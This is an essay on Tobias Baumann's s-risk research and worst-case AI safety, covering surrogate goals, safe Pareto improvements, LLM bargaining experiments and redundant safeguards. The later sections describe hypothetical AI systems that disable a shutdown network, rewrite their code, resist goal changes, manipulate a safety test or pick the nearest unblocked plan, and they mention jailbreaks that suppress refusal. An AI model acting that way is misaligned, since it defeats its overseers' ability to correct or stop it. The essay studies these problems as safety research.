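# Tobias Baumann on worst-case AI safety, and the Center for Reducing Suffering

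## Tobias Baumann, the Foundational Research Institute and the idea of s-risks

Tobias Baumann researches and writes about how to prevent s-risks, short for "suffering risks". An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. According to the *Team* page of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), he worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and researched cooperative artificial intelligence at University College London (UCL). He writes the website s-risks.org and wrote the book *Avoiding the Worst*. He founded CRS with the writer Magnus Vinding in 2020.

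Some of his essays also appeared on the blog of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group that renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020. The blog's posts for June 2017 include the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* (2017) and a conversation between Baumann and Lukas Gloor of FRI about tool use and intelligence. The blog later published his *Risk factors for s-risks*, which Baumann (2019) also published on s-risks.org.

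His UCL research dealt with social dilemmas, situations in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each participant can gain at the others' expense. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) had two simple learning programs play such games. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 4 and the other player 0. A third program, the planning agent, could add or subtract points from a player's score after seeing the moves. Its goal was to maximize the players' total score, not counting the points it added or subtracted.

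The payments therefore affect that total only by changing what the players learn, so the planning agent has to look one learning step ahead. It maximises V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of V(θ₁, θ₂), where V is the players' total score, θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings that determine how often each player cooperates, and Δθ₁ and Δθ₂ are the changes each will make next. Over 4,000 rounds, the players learned to cooperate with high probability, whereas without the planning agent they learned to defect. The payments shrank towards zero because the players rarely defected and so rarely incurred the penalty. In some games, cooperation continued after the researchers switched off the planning agent, but in others it needed continued intervention.

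These are toy games in which each player has a single adjustable setting, but the motive behind them bears on s-risks. Baumann and his co-authors warned that escalating conflicts between artificial agents could become a serious security risk, and conflict is one of the routes to astronomical suffering that he describes elsewhere. When the Sentience Institute (2021) interviewed him in June 2021, he was working towards a PhD in machine learning at UCL. He submitted his thesis there, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the following February for the degree of Master of Philosophy.

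### Two definitions of s-risk

Two definitions of s-risks are in circulation, and versions of Baumann's FAQ credit both to *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. The version on the FRI blog, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risk FAQ* (2017), defines s-risks as events that would cause astronomical suffering, an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The version on the CRS website, Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, includes that wording further down but opens with a definition based on suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to all the suffering expected in the future.

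In a footnote to another essay, *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, in the version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Baumann narrows the second definition again. He specifies that the yardstick is expected "action-relevant" suffering, meaning future suffering that people can do something about. He adds that the suffering beyond anyone's influence may be far greater.

This changes which events count as s-risks. If all suffering on Earth so far is one unit, an event that would cause 100 units is an s-risk under the first definition. Now suppose the universe's expected future suffering is a million units, nearly all of it in places nobody can reach. The event is one ten-thousandth of that total, which is hardly significant. But if people can influence only 500 of those million units, the event is a fifth of the suffering they can influence, so it counts as an s-risk again.

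An event can also meet the second definition but not the first. If the expected future suffering that people can still influence is only half a unit, an event that causes 0.3 units would be highly significant, yet it would cause less suffering than Earth's past has contained. The first definition sets a fixed threshold, while the second measures an event's share of the expected suffering that people can still influence. The second is arguably better for setting priorities, but whether something is an s-risk would then depend on a forecast of the whole future, and that forecast could change.

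In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) separates whether something is an s-risk from whether anyone can influence it. An s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Astronomical suffering in an unreachable part of the universe would still qualify. Baumann calls such suffering lamentable but not worth effort, although he notes that some decision theories allow for influence even over regions with no causal connection to ours.

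### How s-risks differ from extinction and existential risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk is the first half of that definition. For the second half, the review *Extinction of the human species* lists irrecoverable collapse short of extinction and some dystopian scenarios.

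S-risks concern how much suffering the future contains, so one can occur without extinction. In Baumann's examples, an empty universe, in which intelligent life has ended and nothing suffers, is an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. An uncontrolled AI could be both if it destroyed humanity's prospects and also created suffering on a huge scale. His example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk is "suffering subroutines", computations that are useful to a flourishing civilisation but resemble the processes behind pain in our own brains closely enough to suffer. Such a civilisation might run enormous numbers of them and still achieve all its goals.

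Max Daniel, who represented FRI at a conference in Boston in June 2017, classified risks differently. In his talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), he sorted them by scope (how many individuals they affect) and severity (how bad the outcome is for each one). A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Extinction affects all future human generations and removes everything of value. S-risks exceed extinction in both scope and severity, since they could affect sentient life throughout the universe and add something worse than nothing. They are therefore a subclass of existential risk, and Daniel called them the worst kind.

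He then qualified this. Suppose a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity's full potential, so an s-risk would have come about without an existential catastrophe. But if "potential" means the potential for a future free of suffering, Baumann adds, every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. The disagreement is about what "potential" means, which depends on one's values. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise the whole field for building values into its definitions. In their view, its dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of vast amounts of value, on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share.

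The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Daniel pointed out that disaster shelters may save humanity from extinction but do little to change how the future goes if humanity survives. A superintelligent AI that reliably shut itself down after 1,000 years would do little against extinction but would prevent any s-risk that needed longer than that.

### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

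Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. He offers his scenarios as informed guesses and keeps them short because a vivid example tends to look more representative than it is. He writes that all of them together might account for only a small fraction of the risk.

Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to cause a great deal of suffering. Those responsible don't want the suffering, but they are indifferent to it or unwilling to pay for an alternative. Factory farming is too small to be an s-risk, but it follows the same pattern, as the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat involves miserable conditions for animals. A future AI system might cause an incidental s-risk by running vast numbers of simulated minds to learn about human psychology, if those minds can suffer.

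In agential s-risks, somebody intends the harm. Sadism is the simplest case, and Baumann adds hatred between groups and the desire for revenge. War with advanced technology could combine all of these, and one side might threaten to cause a worst-case outcome to force the other to yield. He thinks powerful people with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits make every agential risk worse, and cites Hitler and Stalin as examples.

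Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals already suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and if similar life were common on many planets, the total suffering could be astronomical. If humans spread wild animals to other planets, Baumann would class the result as incidental. He considers natural s-risks the least worrying of the three types, since nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

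Baumann doesn't put a number on the likelihood of s-risks. In an introduction to the subject, Baumann (2017) argues only that the probability isn't negligible. One of his reasons is that s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, so the chance that at least one of them does may be more than negligible even if each scenario is highly unlikely. This argument works only if the individual probabilities aren't minute, because otherwise their sum could still be negligible. Factory farming is better evidence, because it is a real case in which new technology and indifference were enough to cause suffering on an enormous scale, without malice. Extending this precedent to s-risks requires further assumptions, usually that artificial minds can suffer and that people will create them in huge numbers. Baumann calls artificial sentience plausible in principle and the debate about it unsettled.

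### The moral views behind the priority

Almost everyone agrees that suffering is bad, all else being equal, so hardly anyone would object to preventing s-risks. The case for prioritizing them over other good causes requires stronger premises, and it usually rests on two.

The first is suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Most of them leave room for other values, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) explains. One of its thought experiments asks whether you would fly to a planet where 1,000 beings live in misery and help them, or to an empty planet where you could create 1,000,000 happy ones. Many people would help the 1,000. Another offers a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Some people would accept the torture,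 which is a problem for the view that nothing can outweigh such suffering. The reply is that accepting this trade for yourself doesn't justify imposing it on someone else.

Classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering symmetrically, can accept that s-risks are terrible and still put preventing extinction first. Baumann explains the choice between these priorities with two ratios proposed by Althaus. The normative ratio is how much happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. The empirical ratio is how much suffering the person expects in the future relative to happiness. The higher the product of the two, the stronger the case for working on s-risks. Someone who thinks it takes 100 units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering, and who expects one unit of suffering for every 50 of happiness, gets a product of 2 and so expects the future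 to be bad on balance. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally gets 0.02 from the same forecast and has good reason to work on preventing extinction.

Longtermism, the second premise, is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the most important moral tasks today. Baumann's introduction argues for it, without using the word, on the usual grounds that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs and that the future will probably contain far more beings than are alive now. He is more cautious than some longtermists, and says in a footnote that he doesn't think the far future is many orders of magnitude more important than the present. Without longtermism, a suffering-focused person might reasonably work on reducing suffering in today's factory farms instead.

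### FRI and the standing of its blog

FRI held both views. It grew out of essays by Brian Tomasik, who began posting them online in June 2006 and later titled the collection *Essays on Reducing Suffering*. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik started a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. FRI was founded that month. Volunteers did all of its work in 2013, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page puts FRI's 2014 spending at $28,422.

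In these years FRI was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity, and had no separate legal existence. EAF was part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to help others most. On 6 March 2020 FRI announced that it had become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). It called the old name "confusing and grandiose" for a small research group, and noted that UK law protects the term "institute" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). It left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. By then the group had moved to London and shifted its strategy towards building a research community around s-risks. At the end of 2021 CLR moved its operations to an independent UK charity, and EAF ceased operations in 2025.

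The FRI blog, which carried Baumann's essays, opened on 19 June 2017 and was less official than FRI's main website. In *Launching the FRI blog*, Daniel explained that posts might assume more specialist knowledge than the main articles, and that the two also differed in the extent of agreement among staff. The blog also reposted relevant pieces from researchers' personal sites, including Baumann's essay on focus areas, which appears below a notice that researchers on the blog "are free to explore their own ideas" about how best to reduce suffering.

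His essays were therefore not FRI policy, though they were close to it. In *Our Mission*, FRI's former mission page, Gloor named safety mechanisms for AI, especially ones that target astronomical suffering, among the most promising interventions the group had found. Baumann took up that priority in his essays on worst-case AI safety, which is technical work to prevent s-risks whether or not anyone succeeds in aligning AI with human values. But FRI did not adopt his particular list of measures by publishing it.

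## What worst-case AI safety is and the case for it

Baumann made the case for worst-case AI safety in July 2018, in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. Most AI safety researchers work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue human values or their users' intentions. Baumann asks instead how to design powerful AI systems so that they reliably avoid s-risks. He divides this aim into three parts:

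- The AI does not create large amounts of suffering as a means to its own goals.
- Other agents have no reason to threaten the AI with great harm in order to extort something from it.
- The AI does not make illegitimate threats of its own, or at least does not carry them out.

Not causing suffering as a means to an end would prevent incidental s-risks, while the two conditions on threats concern agential ones. Baumann considers these two conditions about equally important at first sight. Non-technical work, such as improving international cooperation or moral advocacy, might also reduce s-risks, and he leaves open whether technical work is more valuable.

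Other writers had the idea before Baumann and called it "suffering-focused AI safety". In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding cites work by Lukas Gloor from 2016 and by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2017 alongside Baumann's. Vinding suggests that such work may do more good than pushing for a pause in AI development.

### Alignment and fail-safe measures

Alignment doesn't rule out s-risks, since an AI's users may be indifferent to the suffering it causes. But Baumann regards alignment and worst-case safety work as complementary. Engineers will design these systems from scratch, so he sees little reason for precautions against suffering to conflict with alignment. He thinks a good result would be an AI that is under control and has many such precautions.

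Worst-case AI safety also overlaps with fail-safe measures, which are design features that limit the damage if an attempt to align an AI fails. A successful measure would make the failure "benign", meaning it involved no vast amount of suffering. People who care mainly about human survival could want such measures too. But Baumann doubts that fail-safes can do much for alignment itself, because if designers forbid one harmful plan, the AI may choose the most similar plan they forgot to forbid (the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem).

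Some worst-case measures address risks that remain even when alignment succeeds. Suppose an AI manages a large fortune and has correctly learned what people value. Another AI that wants the money could threaten to do whatever people would hate most, such as killing them. The first AI is a target because it cares about the right things, so a fail-safe measure for failed alignment would never come into play. Baumann proposes giving the AI a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that draws threats away from what matters.

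### How surrogate goals work

According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work there in 2016. Baumann coined the term and published the first essay on the idea in December 2017, and the FRI blog reposted the essay in February 2018.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent, Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice's original goals are a utility function U, which assigns a value to every outcome. To deflect the threat, she adds a term V and now acts on U + V. V gives great weight to preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If all goes well, Bob now threatens to make the sphere rather than to kill her.

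Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob threatens to destroy something worth 100 to Alice unless she hands over 5. Nine times in ten she hands it over, and one time in ten she refuses and Bob carries out the threat. On average, she loses 4.5 per threat from giving in (0.9 × 5) and 10 from the destruction (0.1 × 100). Now suppose Bob threatens to make the sphere instead, and Alice responds exactly as before. She still loses 4.5 from giving in, but the expected loss of 10 disappears because the sphere harms nobody. Surrogate goals therefore remove the damage when a threat is carried out, which is the part that could amount to an s-risk, but they don't stop extortion.

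The surrogate goal works only if it doesn't interfere with Alice's other goals when nobody is threatening her, so Baumann picks an object that almost never occurs. Alternatively, the goal could stay inactive until someone makes a threat, but then the agent must be able to tell threats from ordinary trade, which he considers quite difficult.

Bob must also have no reason to threaten the original goal alongside the surrogate. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would target both goals. Even if the surrogate goal were unrelated, Bob might threaten both her life and the sphere to make his threat bigger. Baumann suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants a bigger threat can threaten a bigger sphere.

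The surrogate goal must also be credible, because Bob chooses his threat based on what he believes Alice cares about. If he thinks she is bluffing about the sphere, he will threaten her life, and she is no worse off than before the change. But once she really cares about the sphere, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, because telling people invites threats. Baumann hopes that AI systems can avoid this problem, either because others can simulate them faithfully or because developers can build in the surrogate goal from the start.

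He finds "threatener-neutrality" the hardest condition to meet. It requires that the change make threatening Alice neither more nor less attractive. If it makes threats less profitable, threateners may punish her for adopting it by targeting her original goals. If it makes threats more profitable, she will receive more of them. The balance can also shift with circumstances, for example if new mining technology makes platinum spheres cheap.

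With many agents, surrogate goals require coordination. If Alice's relatives also want her to live but each adopts a different surrogate goal, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a sphere affects only the person whose surrogate goal it targets. Bob may then prefer the death threat. Baumann proposes a shared rule that assigns similar surrogate goals to similar original goals, but he doesn't know how agents would agree on one or whether they would stick to it.

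*Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, a follow-up essay by Baumann, identifies two more obstacles. One is private information. Bob may know that he would lose less by killing than Alice thinks, and so still prefer the original threat. Alice can compensate by making the sphere a more attractive target, but this may bring more threats. In the example above, she originally lost 14.5 from each threat. If she now receives four threats instead of one, she loses 18 in payments and would have been better off without a surrogate goal.

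The other obstacle is that credibility and non-interference conflict. People infer what an agent values from what it does. Alice's daily efforts to stay alive show that she values her life, but Bob cannot observe a goal that never affects her behaviour. She could demonstrate the goal by spending resources on preventing spheres, but that would be wasteful. Baumann returned to these difficulties in December 2019 with two mathematical models, *Surrogate goals and private information* and *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*.

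Yudkowsky, who had independently proposed a similar idea, thought it failed for another reason. Once Alice truly cares about spheres, she has the same motive to protect them with another surrogate, or to delete the goal. Baumann replies that she could commit to making no further changes, though he admits it's unclear how. He also suggests an agent that settles in advance on the best policy for every situation. It could take threats against the sphere seriously because that is the best policy, without changing its goals.

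### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the bargaining goes. This definition includes much of what Baumann wanted from threatener-neutrality. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) worked out the theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

In their main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give way. If both send armies to demand it, the result is a devastating war. The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, but they can tell them to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should decide the same way. Where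 there would have been a war, two leaders now claim the same desert, which does no damage. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise one side could keep its army and take the desert.

Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the commissions reach when they play a game Γ, and let u give the original players' payoffs. A modified game Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, with certainty, u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player. This definition doesn't require an estimate of how likely war was. The derivation in the desert example assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because negotiators who know that the stakes are artificial have to act as though they were real.

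Surrogate goals are a special case of SPIs that a single party may be able to adopt alone. Later work has extended the theory. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) covers players who do assign probabilities to what others will do. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) deals with promises that others can check afterwards by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. CLR also has a 2026 research agenda on SPIs.

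The first experiments came in April 2026, when Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues gave surrogate goals to AI agents based on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens either to spread rumours about a restaurant or to burn its own cash. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

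Simply telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step procedure worked much better. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context. That context omits the fact that the original threat was harmless, so the model can't take the threat less seriously for that reason. Further training (fine-tuning) made responses to surrogate threats match those to ordinary threats slightly more closely, but it had more side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

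The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably follow the procedure at least as well. The experiments tested only the agent that receives the threat. No one has yet tested whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and aim at it, which is the question that troubled Baumann most.

### Importance: a question of values, and of facts

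Baumann argues that work on worst-case AI safety is important, tractable and neglected. Its importance depends first on the claim that advanced AI will transform the long-term future, which he takes from other writers. Given that claim, he thinks the choice between alignment and worst-case AI safety depends mainly on values, and that suffering-focused ethics favours worst-case work.

However, the choice also depends on where the suffering is likely to come from. Someone who wants only to prevent suffering but expects nearly all of it to come from misaligned AI should work on alignment. Baumann thought it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment research were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. One reader disagreed in the comments under the essay, arguing that general tools for giving an AI a goal might work for any goal, including preventing s-risks. The reader compared them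 to Google's algorithms, which answer wildly different queries, and to methods for sorting numbers, which also sort text.

In what appears to be his reply, Baumann accepts that someone could align an AI with the goal of reducing s-risks, which would make the two fields nearly identical. But he says that in practice people will align AI with human values or some economic goal. He also acknowledges that the problem may no longer be technical at this point.

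I think this is a significant concession. If alignment tools can give an AI any goal, then whether it causes suffering as a means to its ends depends largely on what its owners ask for, which is a matter for politics and moral persuasion. The case for separate technical work is stronger for threats, because even an AI with well-meaning owners can be a target for extortion.

### Tractability: what a smaller target saves

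Baumann argues that worst-case work is "somewhat more tractable" because preventing particular outcomes is simpler than making an AI pursue everything people value, especially if human values are complex and easy to get slightly wrong. He also raises the main objection, which is that the hard part may be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave. If that accounts for nine tenths of the difficulty and specifying human values for one tenth, a simpler target saves at most a tenth of the work.

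He adds that work done now may be useless if advanced AI is far off or if researchers build it in an unforeseen way. Since this applies equally to alignment, he concludes that worst-case AI safety is still at least as tractable. His own work on surrogate goals gives some reason to doubt this. An agent with a surrogate goal has to recognise threats, convince strangers of what it values and keep threateners' incentives balanced. Ordinary alignment requires none of this, so at least part of worst-case AI safety is an additional task rather than an easier version of alignment.

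### Neglectedness: who would pay for precautions

In 2018 few people worked on AI safety, and most of them worked on alignment, so Baumann expected progress on worst-case safety to be easy. He also considered future funding, since a field that is neglected now may soon attract plenty of money. Companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment, because an AI that doesn't reliably do what its users want is of little economic use. He saw no similar incentive for precautions against s-risks and doubted that they would ever become mainstream.

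This argument is most convincing for suffering that an AI causes as a side effect. Simulated minds that suffer inside a profitable system are not customers, so they can't switch to a competitor. The argument is less convincing for extortion, because a bank whose AI negotiates with other AIs would pay to protect it from threats, and might well pay for something like a surrogate goal. But the bank would be protecting its own assets, and might not pay to prevent harm to anyone else.

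### The near-miss objection

Another comment under the essay, apparently by Gloor, suggests that a nearly aligned AI may be more dangerous than a wholly misaligned one. He argues that the worst failures, which arguably account for most of the expected harm, would not arise if nobody tried to align AI. The main worry is then an alignment effort that partly succeeds but still turns out very badly overall.

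The simplest example is a reversed sign, a programming error that makes an AI minimise what it should maximise. With this error, an AI built to produce paper clips will get rid of them, and one built to promote human welfare will make people as miserable as it can. The second AI is more dangerous because its designers succeeded in teaching it what welfare is.

Surrogate goals might help here too. If the AI cares most about preventing platinum spheres, the same error would make it produce spheres. But the surrogate goal must be able to absorb unlimited effort, because an AI that needed only one sphere could make it and then devote its remaining resources to causing misery. Baumann also likes a solution by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, which picks two excellent outcomes, B₁ and B₂, and sets U(B₁) = 1, U(B₂) = −1 and U = 0 for everything else. Under certain assumptions, both maximising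 and minimising U then lead to a good outcome.

Gloor thinks near misses are a reason to do worst-case work alongside alignment, with a focus on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals. Baumann, apparently in reply, is more sceptical of the premise. He argues that a completely misaligned AI could also cause incidental s-risks or fight with aligned AIs, and he doesn't think it's obvious that alignment efforts make the most dangerous designs more likely. Even if they do, some alignment work is already under way, so the effect of adding more is what matters. Extra work could turn a harmless failure into a near miss, or a near miss into a success. Neither Gloor nor Baumann offers evidence about which is more likely.

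### A slow transition?

Baumann expected the transition to advanced AI to be gradual, spread across many actors and fairly slow, and he thought this might be a reason for pessimism about anyone's influence on the long-run future. The pace in 2026 seems inconsistent with "slow". In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured progress for the evaluation organisation METR by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's tasks, which are largely software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours for the best public models.

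METR's time horizon trend holds up well under reanalysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Performance on real work lags behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that these horizons are growing more slowly, so the delay could be longer.

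Baumann measured slowness in subjective time or in doublings of the economy, not in calendar years. Even so, an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, and in the eight years since his essay, AI has gone from GPT-2's predecessors to systems that can complete day-long software tasks. His expectation of a gradual and distributed transition has been more accurate, since capabilities have risen along a fairly steady trend and several companies are close to the frontier. A faster transition weakens the objection that safety work is premature, but leaves less time to solve the problems Baumann found in surrogate goals.

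## The safety measures Baumann proposed

Baumann listed concrete measures in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, which his website dates to 16 September 2017, almost ten months before the introductory essay in which he made his general case for the field. He warns that many, perhaps all, of the ideas may prove infeasible, because nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive or what it would look like. Most of them aren't original, and he claims only to have collected them, pointed out how they relate to s-risks and outlined further research.

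Some of the ideas came from FRI. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argued that if an AI escapes human control, the amount of suffering could vary enormously. In the subtitle of the first version, Gloor wrote that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention".

Baumann lists six areas on his own site, but the version on the Center on Long-Term Risk blog leaves out backup utility functions.

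### Combining unreliable safeguards

Engineers often make critical systems safer by duplicating important parts, for example with a backup generator. They also add fail-safe features, such as fire suppression systems. Baumann suggests combining many safeguards in an AI, in the hope that at least one will work even if each is flaky. He gives four examples:

- a hard-coded rule against creating large amounts of suffering
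- a "never cause suffering" term in the AI's reward function, strong enough that other goals can't override it
- separate neural networks that detect actions leading to suffering and shut the AI down if necessary
- a requirement that the AI ask for human approval before it does anything associated with suffering, such as creating new sentient beings

Baumann's example safeguards probably wouldn't fail independently. They all rely on some way of recognising suffering or sentience, so a form of suffering that the designers never thought of could defeat all of them at once. By comparison, five independent safeguards that each failed 30% of the time would all fail together only about 0.24% of the time.

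Baumann doubts that adding many safeguards would align an AI with human values, since it could switch to the nearest unblocked plan. Preventing s-risks, though, only requires that the replacement plan involve much less suffering. He hopes it would, but that depends on the case. For example, if the designers forbid simulations of human minds, the AI might simulate slightly simpler minds that suffer just as much.

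Some evidence now suggests that redundancy can help with a more ordinary safety problem. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard training makes a model's refusal of harmful requests depend on a single direction in its internal activity. If an attack suppresses that direction, the model stops refusing. The researchers repeatedly found the direction, removed it and trained the model to refuse without it, so that refusal came to depend on several independent pathways. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safety training), this cut the attacks' success rate by 90.3–97.3%. It helped that the researchers could measure refusal directly, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI's plan would cause suffering.

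Baumann also proposes tripwires, which would shut down an AI that showed signs of behaviour likely to lead to an s-risk, though he considers them unreliable.

### How strong the penalty must be

A penalty for causing suffering works only if it exceeds whatever the AI could gain by causing suffering. Suppose the AI maximises G − 1,000 × S, where G is its score on all its other goals and S is 1 if it causes suffering and 0 if it doesn't. It earns one point for each machine it builds, and it can build 2,000 machines without causing suffering or 5,000 with a method that does. The harmful method scores 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000, so the AI chooses it. With a penalty of 10,000, the AI would choose the harmless method, unless it found a harmful one that earned over 10,000 points more. If G is unbounded, no finite penalty is always enough, and Baumann notes that the penalty would have to be infinitely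 strong to work reliably.

Now suppose that G can only range from 0 to 500. The AI then gains at most 500 points by causing suffering and loses 1,000, so causing suffering is never worthwhile. Baumann therefore finds the approach more promising if the AI's other goals are bounded.

Even then, the AI might accept a risk of causing suffering. A plan that gains 500 points with a 40% chance of causing suffering has an expected penalty of only 400, so the AI would go ahead. To make it reject any such plan with more than a 1% chance, the designers would need a penalty of at least 50,000. The penalty should also grow with the amount of suffering. With a fixed penalty, an AI that has already incurred it has no further reason to limit the harm.

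With an infinite penalty, the AI might instead ignore every goal except reducing the risk of suffering, since almost every action carries some tiny risk of causing it. Baumann's alternative is a "moral parliament", in which the AI's different goals have votes and an anti-suffering faction holds a large share, maybe a majority.

Researchers studying how to keep AI systems under human control have faced the same issue. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for something closer to the infinite term in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. With non-Archimedean utilities, an agent can treat one consideration as so important that no amount of another makes up for it.

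Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, relies on bounded goals instead. A corrigible agent doesn't resist when authorised people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi scores the agent separately on deferring to people, preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. Nayebi bounds the task reward and sets the weights far enough apart that a lower-ranked goal can't outweigh a higher one. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety violation stays bounded even if the agent learns each of these goals slightly wrong. None of the five goals is about suffering, but the weighting would work the same way if designers knew how to add it.

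### Constraints the AI has no reason to remove

Baumann's main worry is that an AI may have an incentive to remove its constraints. For example, an AI built to maximise factory output might be constrained by a separate neural network that sometimes shuts it down. The AI would produce more without that network, so it would have an incentive to disable it, perhaps by rewriting its own code. Baumann thinks the first line of defence should be to remove that incentive, rather than to rely on the AI being unable to disable the network.

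Baumann suggested building the safety measure into the AI's goals. An AI with the goal of preventing suffering would use its current goals to judge whether to delete that one. Deleting it would probably lead to more suffering later, so the AI would have a reason to keep it. He added that nobody yet had a rigorous solution.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, made progress on a closely related problem, an agent's incentive to resist when authorised people try to change its goals. Holtman designed a safety layer that counteracts this incentive and proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". The agent even has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. But the proof doesn't cover universes with forces strong enough to break the safety features. Conflict between powerful AIs, one of Baumann's main concerns, could easily involve such forces.

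Backup utility functions apply the same principle to an AI whose main goal turns out to be wrong. The idea comes from a paper by Oesterheld. The AI starts with an ambitious utility function, U₁, and falls back on a more cautious one, U₂, if U₁ "fails". If engineers simply replaced U₁ with U₂, the AI would have a reason to resist, since it would achieve less of U₁ afterwards. Instead, they can write both into a single function:

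U = U₁ if U₁ passes a safety test, and U = U₂ if it fails.

The AI pursues U the whole time. Switching to U₂ after a failed test is part of its goal, so it has less reason to resist the change.

The test is the weak point, because an AI that can score 100 when U₁ passes and only 10 when it fails has a strong reason to influence the result. The designers would have to put the test beyond its control or make both results equally attractive to it. Baumann leaves open how to tell whether a utility function has failed. Gloor had proposed "backup goal functions" in 2016 and saw a similar difficulty. He also saw a political one, since people with different values would have to agree on the safety criteria.

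To prevent s-risks, U₂ should prioritize avoiding the worst outcomes. Baumann's example is risk aversion, which makes compromise more attractive than conflict. Suppose an AI can fight for a 50% chance of 100 units of resources, or accept a deal for 40. If it values resources linearly, it fights, because fighting yields 50 units on average. If it values them by their square root, fighting is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the deal is worth √40 ≈ 6.3, so it takes the deal. It gets fewer resources on average, which is the kind of sacrifice Baumann means when he calls backup functions "safer yet suboptimal".

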